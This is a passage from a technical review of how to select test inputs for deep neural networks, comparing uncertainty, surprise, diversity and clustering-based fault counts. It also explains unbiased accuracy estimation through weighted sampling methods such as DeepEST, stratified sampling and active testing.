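On clean data, NCIP had the best ranking of the whole pool for 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and network, and the best first 500 inputs for nine. Its most striking result is on film reviews with a convolutional network, where it scored 0.704 for the first 500 inputs and all the standard uncertainty metrics scored 0.496. That takes it well past the limit of one half that applies to output probabilities in a calibrated two-class model. (DSA scored 0.492 there and 0.511 with a transformer, nowhere near the 95% error share that Zhang and colleagues report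 for it on film reviews.)

Neural collapse probably doesn't explain these gains on film reviews. For the transformer, choosing checkpoints by the collapse measure raised the RAUC of the instability score from 0.715 to 0.851, the largest effect in the study's breakdown. But the measure is a standard deviation over pairs of weight vectors, and a two-class network has only one pair, so as defined it is 0 for every checkpoint and can't be used to choose among them. The improvement must have another source, perhaps the checkpoints the program happened to pick when all were tied. A comparison with 30 randomly chosen checkpoints would help settle this.

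On adversarial images, NCIP ranked whole pools much better than DeepGini (an average RAUC of 0.937 against 0.895) but did only about as well on the first 500 inputs (0.962 against 0.964). Like NCIP, TDPR tracks predictions through training, but it learns its ranking from labelled examples. It scored slightly higher than both on each measure.

### Tests by other teams

Teams other than the developers have tested two of the five methods. Li and colleagues compared DATIS, without its second stage, with DuFP and 21 other methods. Its average rank was 7.9, behind all four simple uncertainty metrics, which ranked between 5.8 and 6.7. It was excellent on clean DBPedia texts but poor on SVHN, where it scored 0.818 on the clean pool against DeepGini's 0.887. DATIS did better when Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested it with small budgets. It was the best method after MetaSel in 27 of the 92 comparisons,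 but they judge its overall performance comparable to that of the simple metrics.

The meta-model was the best method after MetaSel in 43 of the 92 comparisons, more often than any other method. But it was unreliable. Its TRC fell below 0.3 for some models, and its results were particularly poor on CIFAR-100 images with simulated splashes. Training the ensemble and the meta-model also took about 130 minutes for the largest network, compared with 15 for MetaSel.

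The results above for DuFP, MetaSel and NCIP all come from their own developers. This calls for caution, because DATIS beat 15 methods in its developers' tests but trailed maximum probability in another team's. Li and colleagues also found that other specialised methods had no consistent advantage over the simple metrics, despite needing more data and computing time. The three teams also tested a narrow range of shifts, none of them natural. Li and colleagues used artificial corruptions and attacks, Liu and colleagues used only attacks, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used corruptions that the networks had already trained on.

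## Do the selected mispredictions reveal different faults?

A team that labels 100 inputs and finds 90 mispredictions may have found the same problem 90 times. Suppose a digit classifier misreads sevens written with a crossbar. If the pool contains hundreds of them, it will supply hundreds of mispredictions, but the team will learn little after the first few. Ranking metrics such as DeepGini and DSA make this repetition likely because they score each input separately. Two nearly identical images produce nearly identical probabilities and activations, so they land close together in the ranking.

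*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two selections of equal size. One has a misprediction rate of 70%, but many of its errors are near-copies. The other has a rate of only 40%, but the paper considers it the better test because its errors all have different causes. Counting faults makes sense for a team that wants to find and repair them, but the count gives the same weight to a fault behind a thousand errors as to one behind five, so it is a poor measure of how much harm each fault does.

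### Clusters as stand-ins for faults

In ordinary software, a fault is a piece of code that a programmer can find and correct. Nobody can point to such a place in a neural network, so studies count clusters of similar mispredictions instead. Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, describes the procedure for images:

1. Run a separate pre-trained network, VGG-16, on every misprediction and record 512 features of the image. Add the true class and the predicted class as two more.
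2. Compress these features with UMAP, a technique that reduces the number of dimensions while keeping similar inputs close together.
3. Group the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as noise.
4. Count the clusters. A selection reveals a fault if it contains at least one input from that fault's cluster.

*CAFD*, a fault-detection method based on vision-language models, uses the same rule (*CAFD* (2026) also repeats the warning against comparing methods by failure rates).

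On six combinations of image data and network, Aghababaeyan found between 85 and 187 clusters. Ten classes allow 90 kinds of confusion (a 4 read as a 9, or a 9 read as a 4), and the features include both the true and the predicted class, so some clusters may simply correspond to pairs of confused classes. The procedure also discarded 3% to 9% of the test mispredictions as noise, so a one-of-a-kind error never counts as a fault, even if it has its own cause.

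Zhang and colleagues adapted the procedure to other kinds of data, using a language model called RoBERTa for film reviews and one of the malware detectors for Android apps. To choose between feature extractors, they used measures such as the silhouette score. For an input whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, this is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

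A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 0.91 and BERT, a similar language model, only 0.16, so the number of "faults" may depend heavily on the feature extractor. The extractor was chosen on unshifted data, and it is unclear how well the same features separate errors caused by corruption or an attack.

### Retraining on one cluster

If the errors in a cluster share a cause, training the network on some of them should fix the others. Zhang and colleagues retrained a network on 85% of a cluster, then measured the accuracy gain on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for three randomly chosen clusters per dataset.

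| Data | Gain on the same cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Aghababaeyan had obtained similar results on the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks, with average accuracies of 67% against 28% and 69% against 30%. Both networks started at 0% on every cluster because the clusters contain only mispredictions.

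A network can learn to correct many of the errors in one cluster together, so the clusters are not arbitrary. But three clusters per dataset are too few to establish Zhang and colleagues' stronger conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault, especially when the gain on the same cluster ranged from 56% to 98% on film reviews alone.

Averaging over the other clusters could also hide a fault that two clusters share. Suppose there are 85 clusters, and retraining on one raises accuracy by 67 points on one other cluster and by 21 points on the remaining 83. The average gain on other clusters would be only about 21.5 points.

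A common label might explain part of the gain, too. If a cluster consists mostly of positive reviews that the network classifies as negative, retraining on it may make the network predict "positive" more often. That would correct the held-out reviews in the cluster even if they had nothing else in common, but it would not correct negative reviews classified as positive. Retraining on random groups of errors with the same true and predicted class would test this, but neither study reports such a comparison.

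A stronger test starts from faults whose cause is known. In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) introduced defects into the development and training of networks, then checked which groups of inputs exposed them. They clustered all the inputs, including those predicted correctly, using only features of the inputs. The inputs that exposed a defect were concentrated in a few clusters, often just one. Using these clusters to select 9% of the inputs exposed the defects with 100% probability, compared with 65% for the same number of random inputs.

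This supports the idea that similar inputs tend to expose the same fault. But in the steering example, exposing all the faults took combinations of one to five clusters. If one fault can cause errors in several clusters, counting clusters overstates the number of faults.

### How many clusters each metric finds

Zhang and colleagues report that DSA found the most clusters in classification, with an average of 10.16 compared with 6.93 for DeepGini. DSA was in the best statistical group in 12 of the 22 settings. DAT, which combines uncertain familiar inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones, was in the best group in seven settings, although it found far fewer mispredictions than DSA.

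The overall average hides large differences between types of data. Each cell below gives the average number of mispredictions followed by the average number of clusters, both calculated from the study's results for individual settings.

| Data | Settings | Random | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7 | 14.1 / 3.0 | 70.4 / 12.0 | 85.5 / 11.8 |
| Film reviews | 8 | 25.7 / 3.5 | 63.7 / 2.7 | 115.6 / 2.3 |
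| Android apps | 6 | 6.3 / 1.3 | 43.8 / 7.1 | 116.9 / 17.7 |

DSA's lead in clusters comes entirely from the Android apps. On digits it finds 21% more mispredictions than DeepGini but no more clusters, and on film reviews it finds fewer clusters than random selection. (The table leaves out one Android setting for which the study lists more clusters than mispredictions for several metrics, which is impossible. Two film-review pools also have identical cluster counts for all 15 metrics, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

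DAT's seven wins are all on film reviews. On the original reviews with the transformer, DAT found 31 mispredictions in 7.5 clusters, while DSA found 118.75 in 2.5. The gap in clusters was wider at budgets of 500 to 1,000 reviews, where DAT averaged 193 mispredictions in 16.7 clusters and DSA averaged 610 in 2.7. A team that chose DSA for its misprediction count would have labelled hundreds of errors that, by this measure, had only two or three causes.

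### More errors, more clusters?

A metric that finds more mispredictions has more chances to hit a new fault. If a network has $k$ equally common faults and a selection contains $m$ mispredictions drawn at random from them, the expected number of different faults is

$$k\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m\right)$$

With 20 faults, 10 mispredictions reveal about 8 of them, 50 reveal 18.5 and 100 reveal 19.9. Extra mispredictions therefore reveal many new faults at first but very few later.

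On the Android apps, this effect could account for DSA's whole lead. DSA found 2.7 times as many mispredictions as DeepGini and 2.5 times as many clusters, so its mispredictions were no more varied. That may not matter to a tester who pays per label, because DSA still finds more faults for the same budget. But the number of mispredictions doesn't always explain the number of clusters. On the half-adversarial digits, DSA's 125 mispredictions fell into 6.75 clusters, while random selection found 11.25 clusters with only 61.25 mispredictions. DeepGini did best there, with 118.25 mispredictions in 16.5 clusters.

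Zhang and colleagues' method of counting clusters may also favour metrics that find many errors. On the original digits with LeNet-5, a method called PACE found an average of 3.25 mispredictions but no clusters. This suggests that they cluster each selection separately, instead of checking which of the whole pool's clusters its errors fall into. Their clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, needs several similar inputs to form a cluster, so three errors with three different causes would count as zero faults. Comparing equal numbers of mispredictions from each metric, against clusters fixed in advance for the whole pool, would measure the variety of errors separately from their number.

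Surprise metrics do better under another way of counting faults. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) assigns each misclassified input a fault type and measures how quickly a ranking covers the different types. On adversarial images, DSA and a surprise metric based on density estimation produced the most varied selections. The paper attributes this to surprise measuring how much an input differs from the training data. But inputs can differ from the training data without differing from one another. For example, a hundred copies of one strange image would all have the same surprise score.

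### Geometric diversity and standard deviation

Diversity metrics address the problem of near-copies directly by scoring the whole selection. Geometric diversity starts from a matrix $F$ with one row of image features per selected input. Multiplying $F$ by its transpose gives a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, and the score is the determinant of that table:

$$GD(S) = \det(F F^\top)$$

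For two inputs, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that their feature vectors span. Take the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which point in completely different directions, and compare them with (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in similar ones:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36$$

Two identical inputs span no area, so they score 0. With more inputs the area becomes a volume, and a single exact duplicate makes the whole set score 0, so testers have to remove duplicates first. A set with more inputs than features also always scores 0. Determinants of large matrices can be too large for a computer to represent, so Aghababaeyan uses their logarithm.

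Standard-deviation diversity is simpler. It computes the standard deviation of each feature over the selected inputs and combines the results into one number, the length of the vector they form:

$$STD(S) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$, and $m$ is the number of features. The score's weakness is that it increases with distance from the average even when the inputs are copies. With a single feature, the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.50, while 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 have one of 0.37, so two pairs of duplicates score higher than four different inputs.

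To test whether more diverse samples contain more faults, Aghababaeyan drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of the six combinations of data and network. Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with the number of faults in all 30 configurations. Standard deviation did so in 10, and no coverage metric did so in more than five. However, the correlations for geometric diversity were only between 0.25 and 0.39, so two equally diverse samples could still contain quite different numbers of faults.

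These correlations are too weak to make diversity a good selection metric on its own. Across all 30 of Zhang and colleagues' settings, which include steering, random selection averaged 4.01 clusters, compared with 3.95 for selections that maximised geometric diversity and 3.86 for those that maximised standard deviation. Neither metric takes the tested network into account, so the network gets most of the varied inputs they select right. Selecting for geometric diversity found 21.79 mispredictions on average, almost the same as random selection (21.63).

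### DeepGD: searching for uncertainty and diversity together

DeepGD combines geometric diversity with DeepGini. It looks for a set of inputs with both a high average DeepGini score and a high geometric diversity. Checking every possible set is out of the question, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which improves a population of candidate sets step by step:

1. Draw 700 random sets, each as large as the labelling budget.
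2. Combine pairs of sets. The algorithm sorts both by DeepGini score, cuts them at a random point and joins the two more uncertain parts into one new set and the two less uncertain parts into another. Random inputs replace any duplicates.
3. Alter some of the new sets. The algorithm takes the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores and replaces the half of them that add least to diversity with random inputs.
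4. Keep the best sets and repeat for 300 generations.

The search ends with several sets, none of which is better than another on both scores. DeepGD picks the one closest to an ideal point with the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found. This choice depends on the scale of the scores. DeepGini is always below 1, while two example sets of four digits have geometric diversity scores of 13.20 and 18.28. The published distance formula does not rescale the scores, so if the program follows it, diversity will dominate the final choice.

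The evaluation used the fault detection rate, which has the same form as TRC but counts clusters instead of mispredictions. The table shows the results for 100 labels.

| Data and network | Random | DSA | DeepGini | Maximum probability | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 14% | 35% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 11% | 37% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 12% | 23% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
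| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 13% | 33% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 10% | 34% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 11% | 19% | 43% | 43% | 47% |

DeepGD was best or tied for best in every row, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues call it the only technique they can confidently recommend. But its average lead over the next-best method that needs no access to the network's internals was only 2 percentage points at this budget, or about two more faults per 100 labels. On LeNet-1, where DeepGD beat DeepGini by 14 points, maximum probability came within one point of DeepGD without considering diversity. DSA trailed DeepGini on all six networks, which agrees with the older studies but not with the 2026 Android results.

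Even this small lead may come partly from how the study counts faults. DeepGD spreads its selection over VGG-16 features, and the clusters that stand for faults are mostly built from the same features. A method that spreads inputs over a space will tend to reach more clusters in that space, whether or not those clusters correspond to real causes. Counting faults with a different feature extractor would remove this advantage.

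The search also needs careful design. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues replaced their way of altering sets with the standard one, the rate fell from about 60% to 49% on CIFAR-10 and from about 40% to 32.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Ranking by DeepGini alone does better than this on both datasets and takes a fraction of the computing time. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) describes SETS, a later method that reduces computing time by first discarding inputs with low uncertainty and then building the selection greedily from the rest.

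All of DeepGD's fault-detection results come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether it keeps its lead under distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepGini and geometric diversity separately on shifted pools but did not include DeepGD. Their half-adversarial digit pool would be a useful test for it, because nearly all of DeepGini's selections there are already mispredictions, and any further gain would have to come from selecting more varied mispredictions.

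## Can a selected sample give an accurate estimate of the model's accuracy?

A sample chosen to contain mispredictions understates a network's accuracy. If the network mispredicts a share $s$ of the selected inputs and a share $e$ of the whole pool, its accuracy on the selection underestimates its accuracy on the pool by $s-e$.

The film-review transformer has a listed accuracy of 87.57% on the original reviews, but it mispredicts 50.2% of the reviews that DeepGini selects. Using the selected reviews to estimate accuracy therefore gives 49.8%, about 38 points too low. Zhang and colleagues report an error of about 35 points. Most of the difference probably comes from the listed accuracy, which seems too high. When they repeated the experiment with 500 to 1,000 labels, neuron coverage selected only 2 mispredictions on average, so its estimate was close to 100%, and they report that it was off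 by 15.23 points. If the true accuracy were 87.57%, an estimate could be at most 12.43 points too high. An accuracy of about 84.5% would fit both results.

By the same reasoning, the model's accuracy on the adversarial film reviews must have been 68.81%, not the listed 42.89%. Neuron coverage selected no misclassified reviews at any budget, so its accuracy estimate was always 100%, and that estimate was reported to be off by 31.19 points.

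Metrics that are better at finding errors give worse plain estimates of accuracy. On the half-adversarial digits, LeNet-5 mispredicted every input that DSA selected, so the estimate was 0% when the network's accuracy was 50.06%. Labelling more inputs barely helps, because the selection stays biased. With 500 to 1,000 film reviews, DeepGini's estimate was still off by 32 points and DSA's by 66.

The table shows average errors over the 22 classification settings. The values with one decimal are calculated from the study's overall and steering results.

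| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.97 |
| Standard-deviation diversity | 2.16 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.19 |
| CES | 3.3 |
| PACE | 3.6 |
| KMNC | 6.7 |
| DeepReduce | 7.9 |
| Neuron coverage | 13.8 |
| DeepEST | 22.68 |
| DSA | 73.07 |

CES, PACE, DeepReduce and DeepEST all have accuracy estimation as a purpose, but here all four did worse than random selection.

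### The error of random selection

Random selection gives every input the same chance, so the accuracy on the sample equals the accuracy on the pool on average, whatever kind of shift the pool contains. Any single sample still misses by chance. With an error rate $p$ and $n$ labels, the standard error is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the misses follow a bell curve, their average size is

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |z|\, \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dz = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

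The error reported for random selection is ordinary sampling error. On the half-adversarial digits, where $p$ is almost exactly 0.5, the formula gives errors of 5.6, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.8 points for 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. These average 3.9 points, and Zhang and colleagues report 3.96. Averaged over all 22 settings and four budgets, the formula gives about 2.2 points, slightly more than the reported 1.97.

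Random selection's lead over the two diversity metrics could easily be due to chance. Its average has a standard error of about 0.12 points, with three runs for each combination of setting and budget, and it leads standard-deviation and geometric diversity by only 0.19 and 0.22 points.

A team can also use the formula to calculate how many labels it needs. For a network that is 90% accurate, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 140 random labels, and plus or minus 2 points requires about 860. The size of the pool hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

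Absolute error is a poor measure of a selection method's quality when the network is very accurate. On the original digits, the sample selected by LSA contained no mispredictions by LeNet-5, so its accuracy estimate was 100%, which was 1.32 points too high. Guessing 100% without labelling any inputs would have given the same error, and random selection's error was only slightly smaller, at 1.28 points.

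Small random samples often contain no errors, which gives an accuracy estimate of 100%. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested a digit network with an accuracy of 99.05% and found no errors in 18 of 30 small random samples. This is about what we would expect with 50 labels, their smallest budget, because the chance of drawing no errors is $0.9905^{50}$, or about 0.62. The estimates are still unbiased, because samples with at least one error give 98% or less and balance the high estimates, but more than half are too high. Guerriero et al. call this tendency undesirable in critical systems. A tester who finds no errors in 50 random inputs can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%.

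### Random selection is not a diversity metric

Random selection does not encourage diversity, although Zhang and colleagues group it with geometric diversity and standard deviation as methods that do. They advise testers to choose diverse inputs when estimating accuracy. If a tenth of the pool consists of near-copies of one image, a tenth of a random sample will too, on average. An accuracy estimate needs these proportions to match, because the near-copies also count for a tenth of the pool's accuracy.

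Suppose half the frames from a car's camera show the same empty road, which the network always handles correctly. The other half all differ from one another, and the network gets 20% of them wrong. The network's overall accuracy is 90%, and random samples will give that estimate on average. A sample chosen for maximum diversity would take nearly all its frames from the varied half and give an estimate close to 80%.

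Geometric diversity avoided this bias in the study because it found about as many errors as random selection. Unusual image or text features apparently had little relation to whether the tested network was wrong in those pools, which may not hold elsewhere. Neuron coverage and KMNC are also diversity metrics, but their estimates were much worse, so the results support unbiased selection rather than diversity itself.

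### Weighting each label

A tester can favour suspicious inputs and still get an unbiased estimate by recording how likely each input was to enter the sample. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of drawing input $i$ on each draw, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the network mispredicts it and 0 otherwise. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator of the error rate in a pool of $N$ inputs is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

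An input that was five times as likely to be drawn as under random selection counts for a fifth as much.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 inputs. The network is uncertain about 100 of them and wrong on 50, and it is confident about the other 900 and wrong on 18. The true error rate is 6.8%. The tester makes each uncertain input nine times as likely to be drawn as a confident one, so the probabilities are 9/1,800 and 1/1,800. A typical sample of 100 then contains 50 uncertain inputs with 25 errors and 50 confident inputs with one error. The plain error rate is 26%, which is 19.2 points too high. With the weights, each uncertain error counts as 200 and the confident one as 1,800:

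$$\hat\theta = \frac{25 \times 200 + 1 \times 1{,}800}{100 \times 1{,}000} = 0.068$$

This estimator assumes that the tester puts each input back after drawing it. For sampling without replacement, the tester can use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each $z_i$ by the probability that the input ends up in the sample, adds up the results and divides by $N$. If that probability is 0.5 for inputs the model is uncertain about and 0.05 for inputs it is confident about, an error counts as 2 in the first group and 20 in the second.

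Neither formula can correct for the bias in a sample that consists of the top 100 inputs in a ranking. The other inputs had no chance of selection, so no weighting can make the sample represent them. The tester has to draw inputs at random with unequal probabilities, giving every input in the pool some chance of selection.

### What confident errors do to a weighted estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the example, a sample with two confident errors instead of one would give 8.6%, and a sample with none would give 5.0%. The variance of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is

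$$Var(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{z_i}{N^2\pi_i} - \theta^2\right),$$

so an error that was very unlikely to be drawn adds a lot. The next table applies this formula to 100 labels. The last column is for a pool where the network is wrong on 10% of the confident inputs instead of 2%, as might happen after a shift.

| How much likelier an uncertain input is to be drawn | Errors found | Standard error, 2% of confident inputs wrong | Standard error, 10% wrong |
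|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (random selection) | 7 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 times | 19 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 9 times | 26 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 25 times | 37 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 times | 46 | 4.4 | 9.8 |

A moderate preference for uncertain inputs finds nearly three times as many errors in the first pool as random selection does, and it also gives a better estimate of accuracy. A strong preference makes the estimate worse, and errors the model makes with high confidence make it much worse.

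In the first pool, the uncertain inputs are 25 times as likely to be wrong as the confident ones, and drawing them 25 times as often gives exactly the precision of random selection. This holds in general. If $r_i$ is the true risk of an error on input $i$ and the tester sets $\pi_i = r_i/(N\theta)$, the expected value of the sum in the variance formula is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{N^2\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\theta}{N} = \theta,$$

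and the variance is about $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, the same as for random selection. A calibrated network's risk is 1 minus its maximum probability. By sampling in proportion to that number, a tester can find many more errors at no cost in precision.

### CES, PACE and DeepEST

CES (cross-entropy-based sampling) selects a small sample meant to represent the pool. It starts with 30 random inputs. At each step, it draws 300 random groups of five inputs and adds the group that brings the selection's distribution of neuron activations in the last hidden layer closest to the pool's. The estimate is the model's unweighted accuracy on the selection. If the activations have the same distribution in the selection and the pool, the share of errors should be similar, though this isn't guaranteed.

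Guerriero and colleagues (2021) compared CES with random selection on five networks, using 200 labels and 30 repetitions. Measured by the ratio of mean squared errors, CES was 2.5 times as precise as random selection on one network and 0.83 to 1.05 times as precise on the other four. On photographs in 100 classes, its estimates began to diverge at 200 labels, whereas the error of random selection reliably shrinks as labels are added.

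PACE sorts the pool into clusters and selects representatives from each. The unweighted accuracy on these representatives is a good estimate only if PACE selects from each cluster in proportion to its size and the network gets the representatives wrong about as often as the other inputs in their cluster. DeepReduce first selects inputs that preserve neuron coverage, then adds more so that the sample matches the pool's distribution. Both methods are heuristics and don't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

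DeepEST, which Guerriero and colleagues proposed in 2021, deliberately looks for errors and then corrects for having done so:

1. Draw the first input at random.
2. For each later input, choose between two ways of drawing. With probability 0.8, draw in proportion to weights based on confidence, surprise or both. With probability 0.2, draw at random from the unlabelled inputs.
3. Record $q_{k,i}$, the overall probability with which step $k$ selected input $i$, and label the input.
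4. Estimate the pool's error rate from this step. Errors already found count once each, and the new input stands for everything still unlabelled: $\hat\theta_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in s_k} z_j + \frac{z_i}{q_{k,i}}\right)$, where $s_k$ is the set of inputs selected earlier.
5. Average the estimates from all steps and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose the pool has 10,000 inputs, the tester has already found 4 errors, and the network also gets the next input wrong. If that input was drawn with probability 0.002, it counts as 1/0.002 = 500 errors, so the estimated error rate at this step is (4 + 500)/10,000, or 5.04%. If the network had got that input right, the estimate would have been 0.04%.

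Errors on inputs that look harmless can also distort the estimate. An input with no weight can enter the sample only through the random draws, with a probability of about 0.2/10,000. If the model misclassifies that input, the error adds about 500 percentage points to the estimate for that step and 2.5 points to the final average over 200 steps. Under random selection, one error in 200 labels adds half a point.

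### DeepEST without its correction

Zhang and colleagues report an estimation error of 22.68 points for DeepEST, which is hard to reconcile with an unbiased estimator. They write that they calculate the estimated accuracy from the selected set, and they don't mention DeepEST's weights. If they used the unweighted accuracy for DeepEST too, its estimation error should be close to the share of misclassified inputs among its selections minus the share in the pool. The table compares the reported error with this difference for all seven digit settings.

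| Pool | Network | Errors in 125 labels | Pool error rate | Gap without correction | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | LeNet-1 | 38.00 | 5.14% | 25.3 points | 25.57 points |
| Original | LeNet-4 | 36.00 | 3.21% | 25.6 | 26.08 |
| Original | LeNet-5 | 34.75 | 1.32% | 26.5 | 26.35 |
| Half corrupted | LeNet-5 | 47.00 | 7.93% | 29.7 | 30.28 |
| Half adversarial | LeNet-5 | 107.00 | 49.94% | 35.7 | 36.44 |
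| Label shift | LeNet-5 | 33.75 | 1.03% | 26.0 | 25.43 |
| Half from EMNIST | LeNet-5 | 55.75 | 7.24% | 37.4 | 35.34 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. The small differences probably arise because the reported errors weight all four budgets equally, while the counts give more weight to the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly scored DeepEST without its correction, although only checking their code could confirm this. They attribute the large error to DeepEST selecting too many mispredicted inputs to be representative, but DeepEST does this by design, and the correction is there to account for it.

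The 2021 experiments show how much the correction matters. One used 200 labels to estimate the accuracy of a LeNet-5 digit classifier with the same accuracy, 98.68%. The version of DeepEST that relies on DSA was 0.85 times as precise as random selection, and the version that combines DSA with confidence was 16.8 times as precise. Random selection has a standard error of 0.8 points here, so these ratios correspond to typical errors of about 0.9 and 0.2 points, compared with the 26.35 points that Zhang and colleagues report.

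Their conclusion that purpose-built methods lose to random selection therefore doesn't apply to DeepEST, which they did not test as designed. It does apply to CES, which is meant to use the plain accuracy, and probably to PACE and DeepReduce, which aim for a representative selection. Under label shift, CES had a lower average error than random selection (1.06 points against 1.59), but those averages cover only three settings.

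### DeepSample

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods, some of them new, each with its corresponding estimator. The experiments used nine image classifiers and two steering networks, with five budgets from 50 to 800 labels and 30 repetitions.

The first, simple unequal probability sampling, is the Hansen-Hurwitz scheme from the example above. It draws each input with probability proportional to a score, such as 1 minus the model's highest class probability.

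The second, stratified sampling, divides the pool into ten groups with similar scores, draws at random within each group, and weights the group results by size:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{P} N_p\,\hat\theta_p$$

Here $N_p$ is the size of group $p$ and $\hat\theta_p$ is the share of errors among its labelled inputs. Under Neyman allocation, the number of labels each group gets is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the errors within it. That standard deviation isn't known in advance, so Guerriero and colleagues use the standard deviation of the score instead.

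In the example with 100 uncertain and 900 confident inputs, the ideal allocation gives 28 labels to the first group and 72 to the second. The standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for random selection. If the network is actually wrong on 10% of the confident inputs, the same allocation gives a standard error of 3.3 points, still slightly better than the 3.5 of random selection. Stratified sampling remains reliable because it guarantees a fixed number of labels for the confident inputs, so no single error among them can have a very large weight.

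The following counts are mispredictions among 200 labels, with confidence as the score. They are averages over three networks for each dataset.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal probability sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

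On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most methods estimated accuracy about as well as random selection did, except DeepEST and a two-stage method that first picks a group and then an input within it. On MNIST, unequal probability sampling found nearly five times as many errors as random selection without a clear loss of precision, which is consistent with the calculation for calibrated networks. A team can use one labelling budget both to find errors and to estimate accuracy, as long as it samples the inputs and applies the weights.

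On CIFAR-100, with confidence as the score, random selection, stratified sampling and a related method gave significantly better estimates than the rest. Guerriero and colleagues had found in 2021 that a CIFAR-100 network was often wrong even when it was confident, so strong weighting could be expected to reduce precision. The two-stage method was affected most. A few confident errors made its estimates so inaccurate that, for two of the three MNIST networks, its estimation error was larger with 800 labels than with 50.

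Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, random selection was among them in 12, and DeepEST was among them in none. DeepEST's good results from 2021 came mainly from the version that combines confidence with DSA, while these later comparisons used only one score at a time. Even in 2021, DeepEST with confidence alone was less precise than random selection on all five networks.

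DSA gave the most precise estimates for classification in 112 of 270 configurations, more than confidence (73) or LSA (85). DSA is therefore a good guide for weighted sampling, even though it gave the worst plain estimates in the 2026 comparison. This may be partly because its weights are less extreme. Unequal probability sampling based on DSA found only 24.7 errors on MNIST, compared with 69.8 for confidence, so it stayed much closer to random selection. Asgari and colleagues also found scores based on internal representations more robust for estimating the accuracy of code models.

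In both studies by Guerriero and colleagues, the pools came from the same image collections as the training data, without corruption or attacks. The weights keep an estimate unbiased under any shift, because they depend only on how the tester drew the sample. But a shift that produces many confident errors could make the estimate less precise than one from random selection. Stratified sampling with a fair number of labels in every group is the safer choice until someone runs these comparisons on shifted pools.

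### Active testing

Machine-learning researchers have developed similar methods under the name active testing. *Active Testing* (2021) starts from the same problem, that choosing test points with the help of the model creates a selection bias, and reports accurate estimates from far fewer labels than uniform sampling needs. The tester draws one input at a time without replacement and can update the probabilities after each label. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) corrects for this. It multiplies the loss on the $m$-th of $M$ labelled inputs by

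$$V_m = \frac{M-m}{N-m} + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m}{Q_m},$$

where $Q_m$ is the probability with which the tester chose that input from those that remained, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability it would have had under uniform sampling. For a classifier, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If all remaining inputs were equally likely, the two probabilities are the same and the weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000 with a budget of 100, a first input drawn with five times the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.28, and one drawn with half the uniform probability gets 1.90. When the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

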